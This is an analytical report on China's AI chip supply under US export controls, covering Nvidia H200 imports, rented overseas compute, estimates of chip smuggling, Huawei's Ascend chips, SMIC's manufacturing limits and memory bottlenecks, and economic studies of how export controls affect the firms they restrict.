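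ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August 2026, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Roughly 600,000 chips remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

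On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Kress also said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and the H20, and Nvidia gave no figure for the H200 alone. The company announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day.

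The revenue and the Hong Kong stockpile are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters, or some may still belong to Nvidia or a distributor. The reported number of chips could also be too high.

If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added almost a fifth to the IFP's estimate of China's stock. Known deliveries to the mainland total tens of thousands of chips. American controls explain why China lacks Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, but for most of 2026 Beijing's own policy did more to keep out the H200, and Beijing could change that policy quickly. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describe several ways to ease the shortage, and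 the article suggests that the Hong Kong chips could be allowed in gradually in small numbers.

### Chips designed in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed compute in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Its 1.25 million Ascend chips provide about as much compute as 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,000 H100s.

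Chinese chips make up a smaller share of computing power than of shipments because they are slower. Goldman Sachs expects them to make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). They deliver 10% to 30% as much computing power per watt as imported chips, and each unit of computing power costs two to four times as much to install.

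Supply may reach 3.5 million chips this year, including about 1.6 million from Huawei, according to the Financial Times report. Chinese companies want far more than 5 million. About a million of the 3.5 million come from factories abroad, so Washington has some control over this source too. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to ByteDance and Baidu since the November rule tightened the presumption about contract chipmaking.

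Huawei's output is small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia makes. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute gives an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States. Both figures compare a year's production, so they indicate how slowly Chinese chips could replace lost foreign supply.

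### Capacity rented abroad

Rented machines matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The data centre's distance from the engineers matters little during training, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside it. ChinaTalk had expressed doubt in April that distant machines were much use for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data to and from China.

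ChinaTalk's November model puts the rented share at a fifth, or a third if only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are counted. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The United States has never allowed sales of those chips to China, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them, though the traces can't show which.

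Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. Data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data. The concentration in Johor should make the November rule easier to enforce, at least against the capacity that researchers can already trace.

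ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November Oracle dropped a reported deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years because American officials had raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

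The exemption for recommender systems will partly determine how much rented capacity China loses. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the machines there rank videos, ByteDance could keep using them. Chinese developers could also try to rent computing power inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that some already do but that most prefer other countries, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

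The loss would affect some Chinese companies more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than some of their rivals, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Moonshot had been discussing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, where the rule also applies.

### Smuggled chips

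Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as Elon Musk's company xAI then had. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, then adjusts for false reports and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each is likely to handle, which gives a median of 700,000.

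The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for 10% to 80%. At the low end of the overall estimate, smuggling is a minor source of compute and most of it has already been detected. At the high end, smuggling has brought in more compute than legal imports and Chinese production combined.

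Other estimates are lower, but they overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that estimate to reach its April figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the same work. All three also use many of the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

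ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after one alleged smuggling case became public. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, though it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Confirmed cases are much smaller. For example, one plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global.

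Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as how they treat goods in transit, so the gap is suggestive at best.

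#### Megaspeed

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the other 50,000 are suspected of having gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, says Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may have ties to China.

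According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed's reported purchases total $7.5 billion or more. The allegations remain unproven. Chips missing from an inventory could be in storage or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China. If all of them did, Megaspeed would account for about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

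### What the shortage costs

Prices are better evidence than any of these totals that Chinese companies can't get all the compute they want. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China, according to the Financial Times. If smuggling had made up for the controls, competition among sellers should have brought the price much closer to the world level.

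The $2.2 million difference includes smugglers' profits and payment for the risk of arrest, and Beijing's limits on the H200 increase demand for smuggled chips. So the price doesn't measure how much compute China would have without American controls. Still, it is strong evidence that the controls reduce the supply of the best chips, even though buyers have found ways around them.

Smuggling doesn't seem large enough to close the gap with the United States either. Closing it would take millions of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of what its developers need for training.

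### From a shortfall to a delay

A shortfall in compute is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose a country's compute multiplies by *g* each year, and it suddenly loses part of its supply, so that only a fraction *f* remains. It returns to its earlier level after *d* years, when

*f* × *g*^*d* = 1, which gives *d* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*).

If the country then goes on growing at the same rate, it stays *d* years behind where it would have been.

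As an illustration, take the IFP's forecast for the end of 2027. Nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If both vanished, about 60% would remain. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the delay would be

ln(1/0.6) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.51 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.56 years, or about 7 months.

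| Yearly growth in compute | Delay if 60% remains |
|---|---|
| 1.88 times | About 10 months |
| 2.5 times | About 7 months |
| 5 times | About 4 months |

Faster growth shortens the delay because China sooner replaces the computing power it lost. The middle rate in the table is the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide since 2024, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's growth may be slower. The lowest rate is IDC and Inspur's forecast for China in 2026, and the highest is an assumption for comparison.

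The 60% also seems to depend on legal imports of American chips that may not arrive. The IFP expected about 65% of China's compute at the end of 2027 to run on American-designed chips. If all the rented and smuggled chips are American, they account for about 40 percentage points, which leaves 25 for legal purchases. That is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents out of a forecast total of 8.8 million, nearly five times ChinaTalk's April figure for legal purchases. The forecast therefore seems to include large imports of chips such as the H200, which Nvidia has since stopped shipping. Without any further legal imports, the 60% would fall to about 40%, and the delay would be a year if compute grew 2.5 times annually.

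Other omitted factors would shorten the real delay. Some data centres will get licences, some customers will hide who they are, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips. The main unknown in ChinaTalk's model is how much rented compute the rule will stop. For every 10 percentage points stopped, China's large-cluster compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping a little over half of the rented compute.

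The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable, but a developer that loses a cluster of 10,000 linked chips can't train the same model on 10,000 chips scattered among small data centres, even though the national total is unchanged. A year's delay in compute may also delay AI by less than a year. ChinaTalk expects the gap in what models can do to be narrower than the gap in compute, because developers who are behind can copy methods and train on the outputs of better models.

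## Whether China can make its own advanced chips

The setback to China from losing foreign compute depends on how fast its own factories can replace it. Chinese companies already sell more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. But their chips are slower, many contain foreign parts, and the factories that make them buy most of their machines abroad. China can therefore look anywhere from nearly independent to heavily dependent, depending on what is counted.

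### Four measures of self-sufficiency

The domestic share of units is the fraction of chips sold in China that come from Chinese companies. The share of value weights each chip by its price, and the share of compute weights it by its speed. The share of equipment is the fraction of Chinese factories' spending on machines that goes to Chinese toolmakers.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. It gives their speeds as 2 and 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, respectively.

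| Measure | Calculation | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Value | $1 million ÷ $3 million | 33% |
| Compute | 100 ÷ 775 | 13% |

None of this measures the share of chipmaking equipment that is made in China. A Chinese factory could make all 50 Ascend chips even if it bought two thirds of its machines from other countries.

The actual Chinese share also depends on what is measured. Five Chinese designers shipped 47% of the AI chips sold in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC data reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Huawei alone had 28%, and Nvidia had 34%. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that the domestic share will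 be 50% for the whole year. Measured by compute, though, Chinese-designed chips made up only about a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Chinese toolmakers had about 35% of equipment sales in China in 2025, according to CSIS, compared with 10–15% before the controls tightened.

China comes closest to independence in older chips, where it has about half of the world's capacity, according to CSIS. But domestic production met only about 30% of China's demand for all chips in 2025, compared with the Made in China 2025 target of 70%. The share is probably low because older chips are cheap, while the processors and memory that China imports are expensive.

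Most counts also treat a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company designed it. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. TSMC had made 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei obtained them despite the export controls and was still using them up in 2025.

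### Fine circuits without extreme-ultraviolet light

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with deep-ultraviolet machines, which can't print lines closer together than about 76 nanometres in one exposure. To halve that spacing, engineers print a set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, which serve as the pattern for etching the wafer. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. The walls form long parallel stripes, so the factory needs more exposures to cut them into the shapes of a circuit.

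Repeated patterning costs time and spoils chips. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, the same machine completes a third as many layers in a day. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Suppose the method adds 200 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand. Then

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

of the chips survive, before any other losses. An unconfirmed Korean press report, reposted on the forum SemiWiki, put the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process (the share of chips that work) at about 30% and its price at 50% above TSMC's.

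SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20% more than N+3, but it expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030 because TSMC is improving too.

Chinese lithography machines can't yet replace the foreign ones that SMIC needs for 7-nanometre chips. The foreign machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer detail than dry machines, which have air there. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). CSIS describes a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen,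 which former ASML engineers reportedly built with parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have usable extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

Chinese companies do better in equipment other than lithography. They supply about 40% of the Chinese market for machines that etch and deposit thin films, and Naura reportedly accounts for 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, according to CSIS. Their share is probably lower on advanced lines, since CSIS attributes most of the gains to older processes. A high average share can also mislead, because a factory that bought 95% of its machines from Chinese suppliers still couldn't run without its imported lithography machine.

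### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by a factor of three. In February 2026 China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had estimated 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and described these figures as conservative. Some of the difference may be between capacity and actual output. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is expected to add only a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026).

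On either estimate, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. AnySilicon puts its total capacity at 1.097 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 488,000 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The advanced lines would be between 4% and 12% of that total. SMIC's record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI chips. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, told UDN that the growth came mainly from older processes, including those used to make power-management chips for AI servers, and that SMIC's share of the global contract chipmaking market had stayed near 5.5% for years.

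### Why large chips fail more often

AI chips are among the largest that factories make, which hurts a chipmaker with an immature process. Defects land more or less at random, and a larger die is a bigger target. If *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area, the yield is roughly

*Y* = e^(−*D* × *A*).

Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work. They measure 137 square millimetres, so *D* is about 0.0026. The same factory would then get these yields from larger dies:

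| Die | Area, mm² | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Half of an Ascend 950 | About 400 | 35% |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | About 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

Real yields may be better than the formula predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty section of a chip and sell the rest. But the formula helps to explain why the next chip Huawei announced in 2025 would be less powerful than the 910C. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from SMIC. The two explanations are compatible, because Huawei had less reason to shrink the dies while TSMC was making them.

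The formula also shows that SMIC's wafers probably don't limit Huawei most at present. About 140 dies of the 950's size fit on a 12-inch wafer, and at a 35% yield about 50 of them work. Each chip needs two. So 5,000 wafers a month would supply

5,000 × 12 × 50 ÷ 2 = 1.5 million chips a year,

which is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026. Even on Nikkei's low figure, that is about a quarter of China's advanced wafers. Phone chips and other AI chip designers compete for the rest.

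### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Its makers stack memory dies and run thousands of vertical connections through them, so one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, gets yields of 20% to 30% on HBM3E, the generation it is about to produce, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The gap per layer is smaller, because failures compound across the stack. If losses were spread evenly across an eight-die stack, about 96% of SK Hynix's layers would succeed, compared with about 84% of CXMT's.

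CXMT had 9.5% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, in the second quarter of 2026 and runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). It has done this without extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it has repeatedly missed its target dates for high-bandwidth memory. ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported in April that CXMT had planned to mass-produce the older HBM3 in the first half of the year but was still ordering only enough materials for samples. CXMT was due to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, but in tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

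Huawei has so far filled the gap with foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the December 2024 export controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and breaks down Huawei's output for that year by where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks | 430,000 |
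| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign stacks | 80,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but more than two fifths of the compute, because the 910C is faster. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory looks optimistic, since Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make that memory in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's compute for the year would fall by about a seventh.

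Prices support the view that memory is scarce. Chinese chipmakers have to pay several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory through unofficial channels, according to The Standard, and Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

### Packaging and design software

Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, matters more to Huawei than to Nvidia because SMIC's process is improving slowly. Huawei wants to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, but process improvements will increase density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. A larger package contains more parts that can fail, and one failure can waste the whole package.

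Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience assembling chips, and US controls cover few of the machines for joining dies together. Huawei therefore plans to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Folding doubles the number of transistors above each square millimetre but makes the yield problem worse. At the defect rate in the table above, half of all two-layer phone processors would work, but fewer than 2% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack. Huawei is trying the method on phones first, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

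Design software is a different kind of limit because it doesn't wear out. When the US government blocked sales to China for some weeks in 2025, engineers could keep using the versions they had. But each new manufacturing process requires updated models, because the software has to predict how billions of transistors will behave in a particular factory. The American suppliers refine their models by working with TSMC and Samsung on every generation, while Chinese suppliers have only SMIC's processes to learn from. LogicFolding would also require programs that can divide a circuit between two layers, and Epoch AI lists design software among the advances that Huawei's plan still needs.

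### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 ranged from 200,000, from the US Commerce Department, to 805,000, a SemiAnalysis projection cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. IDC later counted more than 300,000 chips shipped in the first half of 2025 alone, which supports the higher end of that range. The Commerce Department may have left out chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's dies. IDC counts 572,000 for the first half of 2026, so Huawei would have to ship more in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year.

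Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast the whole Chinese market will grow. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to grow by 83% in 2026, to 5 million, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). IDC expects growth of 19% in AI accelerators. The two firms may be counting different products, so TrendForce's 50% domestic share and IDC's 47% may be less comparable than they look.

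### An Ascend chip beside Nvidia's

Huawei's current chip comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits processing a user's prompt, the first stage of answering. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for training and for generating the answer.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Power, watts |
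|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, as sold on the Atlas 350 card | About 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.4 | About 600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | No 4-bit mode | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | No 4-bit mode | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 4.5 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 1,100 to 1,400, by version |

The Russian trade publication CNews (2026) gives a 4-bit speed for the Atlas 350 card that is about a fifth below what Huawei had announced for the chip. Huawei's claim that the card is 2.8 times as fast as an H20 refers to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 wasn't built for, and the H20 has nearly three times the card's memory bandwidth. The B300 does roughly four to five times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as the Atlas 350.

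The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller after accounting for price. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia's B300 as from Huawei's 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth. Serving finished models depends more on bandwidth than training does, so a company that mainly serves models loses less by using Huawei's chip than one that trains them. In practice, Nvidia's lead is wider than a comparison of specifications would suggest, because its software keeps more of each chip busy. DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

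### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system puts 72 chips in one rack. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's machine does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. It uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), so each operation uses more than twice as much.

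Networking is part of the cost. Copper cables can carry fast signals only a short distance, but that is enough inside Nvidia's rack. Huawei needs optical fibre to connect its racks, with devices at each end that turn electricity into light and back. These devices use power, take up space and sometimes fail.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At 2 quadrillion operations a second each, they would match about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's racks. If each chip drew 600 watts, as the Atlas 350 card does, the chips alone would need 4.9 megawatts, about three times as much as the B300s. China can probably supply the extra power. McGuire, who thinks Huawei is falling behind, counts electricity generation among the areas where China matches or surpasses the United States. Chips are scarcer than power, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill only about 180 SuperPoDs.

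In a network this large, the speed at which two chips exchange data can also depend on how far apart they are. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to any other chip at full speed at the same time. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups through another layer of switches. Messages between distant chips share these links and may have to wait. Huawei's specifications imply that each chip can put a terabyte a second into the network, but a distant chip may receive the data more slowly.

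How much this matters depends on the work. Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, consist of hundreds of "experts", only a few of which handle each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds less and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks such models could run well on a SuperPoD but points out that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

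### Will domestic supply catch up?

CSIS makes the best case that China will make its own advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers bought few domestic chips and tools despite years of state spending, but export controls led them to buy more, and the share of Chinese equipment has since more than doubled. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, so it has a strong reason to expand. Huawei has also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months.

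McGuire counters that supply is growing from too low a base. In December 2025 he calculated that Huawei would produce compute equal to 5% of Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027, even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high scenario. His central forecast was therefore too low, but his conclusion didn't depend on it. Releasing the Ascend 960 earlier also doesn't help much if there is no memory to put in it, and Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted supply can't keep up with demand.

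Each side has named dates.

| Date | Plans and targets on the Chinese side | Forecasts of those who expect the gap to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Huawei has the Ascend 960 ready in the first quarter; CXMT expands production of HBM3E | Nvidia's best chip is 17 times as powerful as Huawei's (McGuire) |
| 2028 | China makes 100,000 advanced wafers a month by early in the year | Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's compute if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (Epoch AI) |
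| 2030 | China adds capacity for another 500,000 | Huawei's chips are still three to four years behind (Epoch AI) |
| 2031 | Huawei matches the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by stacking dies | Nvidia has been stacking denser dies since 2028 (Epoch AI) |

The wafer targets come from unnamed sources in the Nikkei report and require a fivefold increase within two years. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished module, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, so a line that opens at the end of 2027 would not add to the chip supply until late summer 2028.

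The evidence favours McGuire and Epoch AI's view that Huawei won't match Nvidia this decade. But China doesn't need to match Nvidia to do without it, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, in which Chinese factories increase the wafers they devote to high-bandwidth memory 18-fold, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but more than the 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress expects China to have in total at the end of 2027.

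An expansion that large would still need foreign machinery. SemiAnalysis attributed SMIC's growth in 2025 to its continued access to imported tools. It also noted that SMIC and CXMT were still receiving large volumes of chemicals and materials that only foreign suppliers make.

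## What the restrictions do to the Chinese firms they hit

SMIC and CXMT still need foreign machines and materials, but the controls have given both a stronger reason to find Chinese ones. Economists have tried to measure how Chinese companies respond to losing American suppliers, and whether Chinese suppliers improve as a result. Their findings conflict on whether the affected companies do more or less research.

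Huawei shows why the effect of restrictions on a firm is hard to measure. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, the year before BIS put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. Its research spending grew by about 12% a year over those four years, compared with about 19% a year in the three years to 2018. The listing may have pushed Huawei to spend more on research, or it may have slowed the growth of that spending. We can't tell which from these figures, because no one knows what Huawei would have spent without the listing.

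### Comparing a restricted company with a similar one

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in restricted companies with the change in similar unrestricted ones. In this invented example, the figures are research spending in millions of yuan.

| Company | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Similar but unrestricted | 80 | 120 | +40 |
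| Estimated effect of the restriction | | | −10 |

The restricted company's research spending rose, but by 10 million yuan less than the other company's. If both would otherwise have increased their spending by the same amount, the restriction reduced its research spending by 10 million yuan. Economists call this condition "parallel trends", and it can hold even if the companies start at different levels of spending.

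Researchers can't see how restricted companies would have done without the restrictions, so they can't directly test whether those companies would have moved together with the unrestricted ones. They can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If the restricted companies were already growing more slowly, the estimated effect of the restrictions would include a gap that was opening anyway.

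The method also gives the wrong answer if the restriction affects the comparison company. Suppose the unrestricted company won customers from its restricted rival and spent 10 million yuan of the extra revenue on research. Without the restriction, its spending would have risen by only 30 million, the same as its rival's. The true effect on the restricted company would then be zero, but the method would estimate it as −10 million.

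### The 2007 rule on military goods

The most detailed evidence that export controls stimulate Chinese innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied the "China Military Catch-All Rule". BIS issued this rule in June 2007, long before the chip controls. It required American exporters of certain goods with both civilian and military uses to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. Many exporters couldn't tell which customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

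BIS's draft covered 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 and kept 59. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only products from the dropped categories. Both groups bought goods that BIS had considered controlling, so they are more alike than importers and non-importers would be.

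The rule cut the affected companies' imports of controlled products from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the American supply.

| Outcome for companies that had imported controlled products | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% |
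| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The companies also filed more patents in unrelated fields, so they were doing more than replacing the goods they had lost. Private companies account for most of the increase. The sample contains too few state-owned companies to measure their response reliably.

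The largest change was among the companies' Chinese suppliers. Those that made the same kinds of goods as the controlled products increased their related patent applications by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02. At that rate, a hundred suppliers that would have filed about two related applications a year between them filed about nine.

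Another weakness in the evidence on suppliers is that Liu and colleagues identify them from tax invoices that begin in 2014, and assume the same companies supplied the same customers in earlier years. A company that developed a good substitute in 2010 and won customers with it would count as having been their supplier all along. The method could therefore select suppliers that succeeded at innovation and miss those that tried and failed.

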